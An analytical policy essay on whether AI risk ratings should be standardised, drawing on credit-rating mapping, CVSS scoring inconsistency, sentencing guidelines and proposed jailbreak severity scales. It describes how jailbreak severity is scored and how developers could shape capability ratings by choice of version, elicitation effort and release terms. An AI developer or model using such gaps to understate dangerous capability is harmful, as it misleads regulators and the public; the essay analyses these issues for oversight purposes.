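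After the financial crisis, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to require the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, to study whether credit rating agencies should use identical terms. The SEC also had to study whether agencies should test ratings under standard economic stress conditions, link each grade to a fixed range of default probabilities and losses, and use terms that meant the same for every kind of asset.

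The SEC's *Credit Rating Standardization Study* (2012) advised against standardising credit ratings. SEC staff wrote the report, and the commissioners took no position on its conclusions. The staff thought that standard terms might not be feasible because agencies used so many different scales and methods. They also worried that standardisation would give agencies less reason to improve their methods and keep checking old ratings. They preferred to make agencies disclose more about their methods and how their ratings had performed.

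If the law defines an AA rating and how to test for it, agencies would plausibly have less to gain from finding a better test. But the variety of scales is a better argument against requiring identical terms than against comparing ratings. Investors can compare two agencies that use different terms if both publish the default rate for each grade and count defaults in the same way. In 2014 the SEC moved in this direction by requiring agencies to report their default records in a standard format, over one, three and ten years.

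### Translating grades by default rates

EU regulators use default records to sort each recognised agency's grades into six "credit quality steps". They calculate the share of borrowers with a given grade that defaulted within three years, average it over a long period, and compare the result with reference rates that date from Basel II. Grades with default rates above all the reference rates go in the sixth step. The step determines the risk weight of a bank's loan under the standard approach.

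| Step | Reference default rate over three years | Standard risk weight for a company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 75% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 150% |

Suppose one agency has a grade called "B+" and another has a grade called "Sound", and about 1% of the borrowers in each default within three years. Regulators put both grades in step 3. The agencies don't have to change their grade names or methods, and a new agency can join with a different scale. If an agency becomes more lenient, more of the borrowers in its grade will eventually default, and regulators can move the grade to a worse step.

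The method needs a lot of borrowers. If an agency gives 100 companies a grade whose true three-year default rate is 1%, which would put it in step 3, there is still a 37% chance that none will default and the grade will look as if it belongs in step 1. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 companies without a default. When an agency has too few ratings, regulators use more judgement, relying more on how the agency defines default and what it says each grade means.

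A good record can also mislead when an agency starts to rate something new. In 2007 and 2008, agencies downgraded thousands of American mortgage securities they had rated highly. Their long experience with ordinary companies had not shown them how those securities would perform when house prices fell across the country.

### Mapping AI ratings without a default record

To map AI ratings in the same way, regulators would need to know how often models with each rating caused a catastrophe. They don't have that record, and waiting for one would mean waiting for the catastrophes the ratings are meant to help prevent. Even a record with no catastrophes would be weak evidence that the risk was low. If 15 models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the true chance could still be as high as 18% per model per year, at 95% confidence.

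AI ratings resemble banks' ratings of governments more than their ratings of companies, because both AI and government ratings concern rare events with few past cases to learn from. Banks' estimates for governments varied widely despite common definitions and formulas, and AI developers do not even share a definition of a "High" rating.

Regulators could instead record a more common event, such as a rating that turns out to be too low. They might count how often a model rated below High is found, within six months of release, to be able to carry out a complete network attack without human help. They would need a common definition of this event, just as mapping credit grades requires a common definition of default. Outsiders would also have to keep testing models after release, or a developer could improve its record by not testing its own. The record would show how reliable each developer's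 ratings were, but not how much harm a High model is likely to do.

A regulator could compare developers' scales directly, as in the Basel exercise, by giving each developer the same 20 case files, arranged from least to most dangerous. Each file would contain a model's test results and a description of its safeguards. If one developer started using High at the seventh file and another at the thirteenth, the second developer's High would belong in a more serious band. Neither developer would have to change its framework.

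But developers might be more candid in an exercise than when a rating affects a release. The German banks' estimates were less biased when those estimates didn't affect capital requirements. The Basel exercise avoided this problem by using only borrowers to which the banks were already exposed, but AI developers don't normally rate one another's models. A regulator's staff could instead apply each developer's framework to that developer's recent models, then compare the results with the developer's own ratings. The regulator would need the original test results and a way to settle disagreements about what the framework means.

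In the formula that Anterola and colleagues use for expected harm, a developer can test how often an attack succeeds but knows much less about how many people will attempt one or how much damage each success would do. As with the fixed LGD values, a regulator could set common values for the number of attempts and the damage, and let developers estimate the success rate. The common values might be badly wrong, but a developer could no longer lower its rating by choosing lower ones.

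## Do different raters agree when they use the same scale?

Often they don't. People who rate software flaws for work share a detailed scale, but in one study they split about 60–40 on some of the questions that determine the score. When some of them rated the same flaws again nine months later, 43% of their severity ratings changed. AI developers are now drafting a similar scale for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), and it could produce similarly inconsistent ratings.

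### Eight questions about a software flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. Companies use the scores to help decide which flaws to fix first, so a wrong score may lead engineers to waste time on a minor flaw or leave a dangerous one open to attackers. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the scores measure severity and that nobody should use them to measure risk.

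Raters answer eight questions, and a formula turns their answers into a score. Four questions are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether another person has to act, such as by clicking a link. Three are about how much the attack would harm the secrecy, accuracy and availability of the system. The last, called scope, is about whether the damage can spread beyond the security boundary of the flawed component. According to the specification, the score should not depend on who does the rating.

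One flaw in Adobe Acrobat let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a malicious PDF. The table shows how the flaw's score changes with the answers to two of the eight questions while the other six answers stay the same. The official answers to those two are "local" and "unchanged".

| | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Local attack** | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |
| **Network attack** | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

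A rater who disagrees with the official answer to one of these questions still rates the flaw High, but one who disagrees with both answers rates it Critical.

### How 196 users answered

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS and had done so for an average of 6.5 years. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups, and each group rated four real flaws from short descriptions.

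About 40% of raters called the Acrobat attack a network attack and 60% local. Raters also split about 60–40 on scope for all five flaws where the researchers examined it. With a 60–40 split, two raters picked at random agree 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, a comparison one participant also made.

The raters did better on some other questions. For a website flaw that works only if the victim clicks a malicious link, 76% correctly said that the attack needs action by another person. For a related flaw, where the malicious code is stored on the website and runs whenever someone visits, only 58% gave that answer. The official guidance counts the visit as an action, but many raters did not seem to know that.

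Poor drafting explains some of the disagreement. One official document says to rate an attack as "local" if one program receives the malicious file over a network and passes it to a second program that contains the flaw. Another recommends "network" if the victim could load the file from a network or from their own computer. A careful rater could defend either rating for a PDF that arrives by email.

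Other mistakes came from not reading the documents. About 30% of participants had never consulted them, and the median rating took five minutes. When Wunder and colleagues asked what the availability question covers, only 38% chose the right answer, and 57% included the availability of data, which the official guide excludes. If most raters share a misunderstanding, their scores can agree and still be wrong.

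Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Raters who used the official documents while scoring were more accurate, and so were raters who knew how the documents treat difficult cases. But all personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy, so choosing experienced raters would probably not solve the problem.

Some raters also worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant thought a minor weakness deserved a Low rating and produced that rating by "arbitrarily selecting" an attack that requires physical access to the device. The rater may have been right about its severity, but anyone who relied on the published answers would have been misled about how an attacker could exploit the weakness.

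These results probably overstate disagreement in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as troublesome, though the flaws they asked about were of common kinds. Their participants also worked alone, while more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores at work.

Review by colleagues helps much more when the question is fairly clear. Suppose panels of five decide each answer by majority vote, and the members judge independently. If 76% of individuals favour one answer, two panels will agree 83% of the time, compared with 64% for two individuals. If only 60% favour it, two panels will agree just 57% of the time. If a regulator appointed a panel to apply an ambiguous definition, another panel might well reach a different decision.

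### The same raters, nine months later

In the follow-up, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to rate two flaws they had rated before, along with two new ones. Of the 59 people who took part, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level the second time.

Counting ratings instead of people gives a lower figure. Of the 59 raters' 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) were at a different level from the first rating, 24 lower and 27 higher. The flaws hadn't changed, and the shifts were almost evenly balanced, so they look like noise rather than growing leniency or strictness.

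The inconsistency was probably spread across raters rather than limited to a few careless people. If every repeat rating had a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people who rated two flaws would change at least one, which is what happened. The follow-up may exaggerate how often ratings usually change, because it reused minor weaknesses that don't fit the scale well and flaws that had caused more disagreement in the first survey.

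This kind of noise could affect an AI developer's safeguards. If a committee rated a model High in March but would have rated the same evidence Medium in December, the safeguards would depend partly on when the committee met. The committee could check for this by rating an old case again without looking at its earlier decision.

### Is one rater stricter than another?

Raters can also disagree with an official score. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Holm and Afridi, in which 384 participants used an earlier version of CVSS to rate flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database. In 38% of cases they chose a different severity level from the database's.

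That figure doesn't show who was right. Some participants in the later survey complained that the database does not follow the CVSS guidelines strictly and that its descriptions leave out important information. The figure also doesn't show whether companies rate their own products too leniently. A software vendor may want a low score for its own flaw, while a company that sells protection against the flaw may want a high one. To detect either bias, a researcher would need to know who gave each score and whether it was too high or too low.

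Leniency is hard to measure when each organisation rates different cases, because a generous rater and a rater with easy cases produce similar ratings. In American banking, however, state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same banks, using the same rating system. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this rotation to measure differences in leniency between supervisors.

In an invented example, two supervisors take turns examining the same group of banks, and higher grades mean weaker banks. The average grade is 2.3 whenever one supervisor examines them and 2.0 whenever the other does. If this pattern holds over several rotations, the banks' condition is unlikely to be the cause. Either one supervisor is stricter or the banks behave differently depending on who is coming. Comparing supervisors this way avoids one problem with comparing banks' ratings of their own loans,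 which is that the lender with the lowest estimate may know something the others don't.

Rotation would work less well for AI, because a developer's next model may be far more capable than its last. It would be better for two auditors to rate the same model at the same time, without seeing each other's results. If one auditor gave the lower rating to most of the models they both rated, a regulator would have reason to look at how that auditor interprets the scale.

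### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, export controls led to a brief suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was redeploying the model and proposed an industry-wide way to score jailbreaks, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. By 4 July it had published a draft, which Mitchell describes as a way to help companies and governments discuss the risks (*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, 2026). Anthropic said there was no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) adds that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find.

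In November the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS and finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, so the similarity isn't good evidence that the two were developed independently. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

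### Four scores for a jailbreak

Both drafts score a jailbreak on four components. The first two cover what an attacker gains from it, and the other two cover how soon it could become a real problem.

| Component | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences | 0 means no improvement on existing tools; 3 means the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
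| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | 0 if it works on only one software flaw | 0 if it works for one action or target; 3 if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the attacker needs less effort and less skill with language models | 0 if skilled people have to steer the model; 3 if a novice can automate the work |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full score if it is public or might as well be | 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

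Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant a fivefold increase, two raters two levels apart would disagree by a factor of 25. The Forum also adds its scores, and its final rating runs from low to critical.

The Forum's and Anthropic's drafts both rate capability gain, but a score on one doesn't translate directly into a score on the other because their top scores mean different things. Suppose a jailbreak removes all the safeguards from a model that is only slightly better than existing hacking tools. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the Forum's draft could give the jailbreak the full 3, because the model now works as well as it would without safeguards. Anthropic's draft would give it less than 4 unless the results reached an expert level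 or greatly sped up experts' work.

Raters could also disagree about discovery because of the wording of Anthropic's draft. Suppose a jailbreak is very easy to find, but the only person known to have found it is a trusted researcher who keeps it secret. One rater could give it the full score because it might as well be public, and another could give it zero because it is confidential. The draft supports both scores, much as the CVSS documents support two answers for the malicious PDF.

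### Scoring one case

Heron's developer receives a report of a jailbreak. A rater gives it the top score for breadth because it unlocks several kinds of routine hacking task, for ease of use because beginners can use it, and for ease of discovery because its details are already public. The rater gives it zero for capability gain because ordinary tools do the same tasks equally well.

Under Anthropic's draft the scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is level 0, "Informational". The Forum's draft also treats capability gain as the most important component, using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the others, so the three top scores can't raise the rating. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it through its usual policies and security ratings.

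A second rater thinks Heron does the tasks slightly better than the ordinary tools and gives the jailbreak 1 for capability gain. The two raters differ by only one point on this one component, but under Anthropic's draft the other three scores now count in full, so the total rises from zero to nearly the highest possible without a large capability gain. The Forum's ceiling should limit this rise, because a low score for capability gain restricts how much the others can contribute.

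It makes sense to give capability gain this much weight, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds little danger, however easy it is to use. But when component scores are added together, a rater's errors can partly cancel out if one score is too high and another too low. If a zero on one component ends the scoring, the other scores can't offset a mistake about that component.

Capability gain is also hard to judge. Anthropic tells raters to lower the score if many of the model's results are useless and an attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. The rater has to know how often the model is wrong, how much expertise it takes to notice, and what the attacker could have done without the model. Most CVSS raters disagreed over questions that took much less research to answer.

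### A baseline that moves

Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. In its example, no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

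Two honest raters could therefore score the same jailbreak differently in January and June, and both be right. Ratings would be comparable only if each had a date and a list of the tools the rater used for comparison. Without the list, raters could also disagree on the same day. The Forum's baseline includes the black market, according to Tom's Hardware, and a former police investigator may know more than a software engineer about what is for sale there.

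As with developers' own thresholds, a moving baseline can also hide a rise in total danger. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the capability gain from jailbreaking the better-guarded model falls to zero, although the public is no safer. A regulator would also need to record what the jailbroken model can do, regardless of what other models can do.

### Raising a score but not lowering it

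Anthropic lets raters raise the final level if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it because the company has no quick fix, the jailbreak works in combination with another, or a single result is exceptionally dangerous.

This protects against a developer that wants a convenient answer after seeing the score, but it doesn't stop the developer from giving a low score for capability gain in the first place. A rater who honestly thinks the formula gives too high a level also has no open way to say so, and may change one of the answers instead, as the CVSS user did.

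Officials and outside researchers could also agree on all four scores but disagree about whether to raise the level. A narrow jailbreak scores low on breadth, which reduces its total, but the draft allows a higher level when a narrow or unreliable technique produces something severe enough, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

Even so, the scale would make their disagreement easier to understand, because they would have to say whether they differed over how much the jailbreak helped attackers, how widely it worked or whether the case deserved special treatment. One CVSS user made a similar point to Wunder and colleagues: "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring". About three-quarters of the participants agreed that CVSS was useful, although most thought that scores depend on who calculates them.

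### Testing the scale before using it

Neither Anthropic's draft nor Tom's Hardware's account of the Forum's framework mentions testing whether different raters give the same jailbreak the same score. A small trial would be cheap. Twenty people from developers, governments and outside research groups could each score the same ten cases separately, then rescore some of them a few months later. Each case file could describe what the jailbreak achieves, how much skill it takes and who knows about it, without explaining how to do it.

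The files should include several jailbreaks with a capability gain close to zero, since a small disagreement matters most there. Half the raters could receive a list of existing tools and the other half could choose their own. If the first half agreed much more often, the Forum would need to publish an official list and keep it up to date. If both halves disagreed equally, the wording of the scores would be a more likely cause.

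Such a trial would test only whether raters interpret the same facts the same way. In practice, raters would also have to establish the facts, and tests of a model's capabilities don't always give the same result twice. Agreement also wouldn't show that the formula measures danger correctly. Wunder and colleagues cite a criticism by Spring and colleagues that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification. To check the jailbreak scales against real harm, researchers would have to find out which rated jailbreaks attackers went on to use.

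## What is lost when local judgement is constrained?

A binding rule stops raters from using what they know that the rule leaves out, but it also prevents some of their mistakes. American federal courts are a good test because judges had wide discretion over prison sentences until 1987, lost most of it, and regained much of it in 2005. Sentences depended less on which judge gave them while the rules were binding, and more once judges could depart from them. Nobody has managed to measure whether the binding rules made sentences suit individual cases better or worse.

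### A grid with 258 boxes

Before 1987, a federal judge could often choose any sentence from nothing to 20 years. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an experiment in which 50 judges read identical case files. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. The experiment probably exaggerated the disagreement, because the judges answered by post without meeting a defendant and made different assumptions about how early a parole board would release him.

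Congress created a commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. They are a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's criminal record on the other. The top of the range in each box is about 25% above the bottom, so a judge might have to choose between 100 and 125 months. Judges could go outside the range if a case had features that the commission had not adequately considered. They could also go below it if the prosecutor asked them to because the defendant had helped prosecute someone else.

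Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so over time each judge should get a similar mix. If one judge's average sentence is longer, the judge is the likely reason. Anderson and colleagues used this to compare the same judges before and after the guidelines. The expected gap between two typical judges in a courthouse fell from 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The gap shrank less in months than as a percentage because sentences had grown longer, from an average of roughly 29 months to 35 on these figures. Congress had also begun to pass mandatory minimum sentences in the mid-1980s, so the guidelines may not explain the whole drop.

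### After Booker

In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court ruled that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were establishing facts that could lengthen a sentence. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Two more decisions in December 2007 gave judges further freedom, including to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the commission's policy.

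The working paper *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) used random assignment to measure the effect. Before Booker, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average got an extra 2.6 months in prison. After the 2007 decisions, this rose to 5.3 months. The published version (Yang, 2014) uses a smaller set of almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that the differences doubled. Law360 describes a later report, with data up to 2017, which found that sentences in most of the cities studied depended increasingly on the judge, although the differences in Oklahoma City shrank.

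Judges also varied in how often they sentenced below the guidelines without a request from the government. Before 2003, a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average was 4.3 percentage points more likely to do so. This gap fell to 3.2 points while a 2003 law required appeal courts to review such sentences afresh, and rose to 7.4 points after the 2007 decisions. Closer review seems to have made exceptions more consistent without eliminating them.

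### Unlike cases in the same box

These studies measure whether a defendant would get the same sentence from another judge, not whether the sentence was right. If every judge gave every defendant five years, the differences between judges would vanish, but a getaway driver would serve as long as the gang's leader.

Many judges thought the grid had a milder form of this fault. Before the guidelines, for example, a judge could consider that a convicted executive had already lost his career and reputation. Under the grid, he got the same sentencing range as someone who had lost neither. Whether that is unjust depends on what one thinks punishment is for, and Anderson and colleagues deliberately leave the question open.

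In 1987 Stephen Trott, then a senior official at the Justice Department, supported the guidelines and urged the commission to leave judges little discretion. By 1994 he had become a judge and changed his mind, writing that "the cure is worse than the disease". In a 1996 survey, 73% of district judges said that mandatory guidelines were unnecessary. In 2010, 75% said that the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one. The advisory system still gives all judges the same starting point, even though judges might be expected to favour their own discretion.

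A rough calculation shows how much better sentences would have to fit each case to justify giving judges the extra freedom. Suppose that sentences under the binding grid missed the right length by 10 months (one standard deviation) because the grid ignored relevant facts. Adding Yang's figure of 2.6 months for differences between judges gives a mean squared error of 10² + 2.6², or about 107. If the extra freedom raises those differences to 5.3 months, the total stays below 107 only if the misfit falls below 8.9 months. Judges would therefore need to correct about a tenth of the grid's misfit to make up for their greater inconsistency. That seems achievable, but nobody can check it without agreeing on the right sentence in each case.

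### How the prosecutor's choices came to matter more

A judge can sentence only on the charges a prosecutor brings. If police find a gun in a burglar's car, the prosecutor may be able to add a gun charge that carries at least five years on top of the sentence for burglary. A lenient prosecutor can ignore the gun and charge only the burglary. *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) uses this example to show how much the initial charge can matter.

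Before 1987, a judge who thought the charges too harsh could often compensate with a short sentence. Under the guidelines, the charges and the facts agreed in a plea deal largely determined the sentencing range. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, point out that prosecutors gained power because their charging choices, over which they already had almost unlimited discretion, now decided more of the sentence. In 1996, about three-quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said that prosecutors had the most influence on final sentences. The share of convictions from guilty pleas rose from 87% to 97% by 2004, though the new mandatory minimums also gave defendants more reason to accept a deal.

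Some lawyers used this power to get round the grid. *Booker Circumvention* (Lynch, 2019) cites research by Schulhofer and Nagel, who found that courts circumvented the guidelines in a sizeable minority of cases, often through local plea bargaining. They did so more where the guidelines differed most from courts' previous sentences. Local judgement survived but became harder to see, because a judge who departed from the guidelines had to give reasons on the record, while lawyers could reach the same result by agreeing on a milder version of the facts.

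Rehavi and Starr followed 36,659 men from arrest to sentence in cases that began between 2006 and 2008. Black men received sentences almost 10% longer than white men arrested for the same offences with similar criminal records. Their odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum were 1.75 times as high, and the decision to bring such a charge could alone explain more than half of the remaining gap in sentences. This doesn't prove discrimination, since the cases may have differed in ways the records don't capture. All the cases came after Booker, so the study shows how much charging matters but not whether the guidelines made it matter more.

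Earlier studies had mostly missed this because they compared each sentence with the one the guidelines recommended. That recommendation already reflected the prosecutor's choices, so the comparison left out any unfairness in them. When Starr and Rehavi compared defendants from the point of arrest, they found no evidence that racial disparity had grown after Booker. The US Sentencing Commission, using the narrower comparison, had reported that the disparity quadrupled.

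Prosecutors also seem to adjust their charges to the judge. Yang found that some judges saw more cases with mandatory minimums than other judges in the same courthouse, and that the gap widened after 2007. Random assignment should have prevented this, but prosecutors can add charges once they know who the judge is. Prosecutors may therefore cause part of the measured difference between judges.

### Experts against formulas

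Sentencing has no agreed right answer, but many other fields do. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions, mostly about people's health or behaviour, with those of a formula or fixed procedure. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, although interviews provide the kind of local knowledge that is supposed to help.

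An expert who sees the formula's answer first and overrules it only when necessary might do better. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Workers hired using the test stayed about 15% longer. But the managers who most often overruled it hired workers who left sooner, even when they chose from similar applicants. If they had mainly been acting on good private information, their hires should have stayed longer.

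This is strong evidence against trusting people simply because they are experts and know the case, but weaker evidence for any particular AI threshold. Researchers can check a hiring test against the records of thousands of workers who stayed or left. The 32-step attack exercise is a plausible proxy for risk, but nobody has checked it against a record of which models went on to cause serious harm, so a developer that overrules it is not rejecting a proven measure.

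### When an override helps

Suppose a common test rates 100 models as either High or not High and gets 20 of them wrong. A rater who reverses ten of the ratings at random should expect to correct two errors and create eight, raising the total from 20 to 26. She improves the ratings only if the test was wrong in more than half of the cases she reverses, so she has to know where the test fails, not just that it is imperfect.

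One way she might know is that the case is rare and obviously unlike those the test was designed for. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Liver patients with early cancer were a similar case, because their blood tests understated their need. But an observer who also overrules the cinema formula whenever the man looks tired will soon do worse than the formula.

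The test may no longer measure what it used to because conditions have changed. The rater may have relevant information that the test doesn't use. She may also have learned from the results of her earlier overrides. Without that feedback, she could make the same mistake for years and grow more confident in it.

AI developers often face unusual cases, because each frontier model can do things that the last one couldn't. Conditions also change quickly, and developers know much about their models that outsiders don't. But they get poor feedback, because they can't tell from a year without a catastrophe whether a low rating was right or they were lucky. They also benefit from low ratings, which makes it harder for them to learn from the feedback they do get.

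The confidence needed to override a rating also depends on whether the developer is raising or lowering it. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the rater should choose High whenever she thinks the chance of danger is above 10%. A developer could then raise a rating on a modest suspicion, but would need to be at least 90% sure that a model was safe before lowering one. This supports a common floor, which lets developers raise the common rating but not lower it.

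### What developers know that a common test may miss

Anterola and colleagues complain that companies often rely on private tests, which outsiders can't use to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. These tests can still provide valuable information. The 32-step exercise, for example, gives every model the same way into the network so that scores are comparable. A real attacker might get in by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of getting in (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A model that raises the chance of tricking an employee to 50% raises the total to 55%, but its score on the exercise stays the same. Its developer might know about this added risk from a private test of how persuasive the model's emails are.

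Developers also know how they trained a model. If Heron practised on networks similar to those in the exercise, its score may overstate what it can do elsewhere. The score may instead be too low if Heron was trained to refuse hacking tasks, because someone could find a way around the refusals. A tester who sees only the score can't tell whether either problem applies.

Once a model is in use, its developer can see how many suspicious requests its filters catch and which customers keep looking for ways round them. A laboratory test can't fully reproduce that experience. But the developer's records include only the attempts it noticed, so a month with few recorded attempts may mean that the filters work or that attackers have learned to avoid detection.

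A regulator could ask for private test results, training records and filter logs, and have someone else assess them, but it can't ask for evidence about a danger that isn't on its list. Developers' staff may be the first to notice a new kind of danger, and they need to be free to act before a committee has defined it, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Freedom to rate a risk higher than the definitions require would be enough for this, since a newly discovered danger is a reason to be more cautious.

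### A threshold too vague to apply

In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that its biological threshold was too vague to apply with confidence. Supporters of common definitions can reasonably say that this undermines the case for letting developers write their own. If a company's experts can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, it does little to stop them from reaching a convenient answer, and outsiders have even less chance of checking that answer.

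But a regulator might have written something just as vague. Anthropic had specialist staff and full access to its models, and it still couldn't find wording that settled the question. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical minimum for biological risk and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support one. A regulator that fixed a precise number anyway would make ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. Anthropic also changed its wording quickly, revising its threshold for new weapons by August, whereas changing a statute could take much longer.

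The admission is therefore a stronger argument for requiring all developers to state how uncertain their ratings are than for setting a common biological threshold. Vagueness is a weaker excuse for separate definitions in the case of cyberattacks, because a repeatable exercise exists.

### Where discretion would move

If every developer had to use the same AI rating scale, developers would still decide what to submit for rating. Developers save many versions of a model during training. Heron's developer could submit an early version, then release a later one and argue that the improvements were too small to need a new test. It could also submit Heron without the hacking tools that some customers will connect to it. The choice of version would shape the rating before the rater saw the model, much as a prosecutor's choice of charge shapes a sentence before the judge hears the case.

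Developers would also decide how hard to look for dangerous abilities. Even with a fixed computing budget, a skilled team can improve a model's chances by giving it better tools and instructions. Suppose Heron completes the exercise in 5% of runs with basic tools and 20% with good ones. Its chance of at least one success in ten runs is then 40% with basic tools and 89% with good ones. If one success is enough for a High rating, a developer that stops work on the tools early more than halves its chance of getting that rating, without breaking any rule about thresholds.

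The third choice concerns release. A rule might allow a High model to go only to "vetted customers", which could mean 50 hospitals or 50,000 people who ticked a box. In the earlier example, Heron added $10 million of expected harm a year if vetting cut its exposure to 0.05 of the public level. If lax vetting cuts exposure only to 0.2, Heron adds $40 million with the same rating. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in their cyber model is weakest on how well release conditions work, so a regulator would struggle to prove the developer's figure wrong.

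A common floor would not avoid this problem. Soon after Booker, the Justice Department proposed guidelines with a binding minimum and no binding maximum, much like a floor for AI ratings. Yang argued that this would give prosecutors more power, because their charges would help determine the minimum. Discretion could shift even more easily in AI. It wouldn't have to pass from one institution to another, since the developer already controls the training, the choice of version and the release.

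A regulator that compared only final test scores would repeat the mistake that Starr and Rehavi found in research on sentencing. Two developers might apply the common threshold identically to the models they submitted, even though one had tested its strongest version for months and the other had tested a weaker version for a week. To see the difference, the regulator would need records, starting during training, of every version tested, the effort spent on each and the version customers received.

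## Can AI capability be measured well enough for one threshold to bind everyone?

Cyberattack capability can probably be measured well enough for one binding threshold, at least at the lowest level of danger. Government testers already run models from rival companies through the same simulated attack with the same computing budget. No existing test would justify a binding number for biological weapons. A workable formula exists for automated AI research, but the threshold proposed so far could miss years of rapid progress.

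Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum threshold in all three areas. Their paper is a good guide to what can be measured because they say where their method fails.

### Putting a price on misuse

The paper applies its formula for expected harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to cyberattacks by dividing cybercrime into ten kinds, from password theft to attacks on national infrastructure. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

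One of the ten kinds is ransomware against large companies. The paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and $4 million of harm per success. It then assumes that public access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. Since the model completed the 32-step exercise in six of ten runs, the paper assumes that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

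The ten kinds total $67.9 billion. The next step is to multiply each kind's amount by a factor for how many attackers could get hold of the model.

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
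| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

The release factors are the researchers' own guesses, and the success rates are not much more reliable. In the paper, multiplying the probabilities of each stage gives an 8.4% chance of a successful ransomware attack instead of 60%. At that lower rate, the same 5,000 attempts would add $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues note this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

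The $12 billion also covers only the harm from extra attempts. If existing attackers used the model too and it raised their success rate from the assumed 50% to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

The formula also doesn't justify setting the threshold at a completed attack. By the paper's figures, a model that never completes the exercise would still add about $50 billion a year in harm, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple crimes that the exercise doesn't measure. This is 50 times the $1 billion that the paper uses as its reference point for unacceptable harm, so anyone who took the formula literally would set the threshold much lower.

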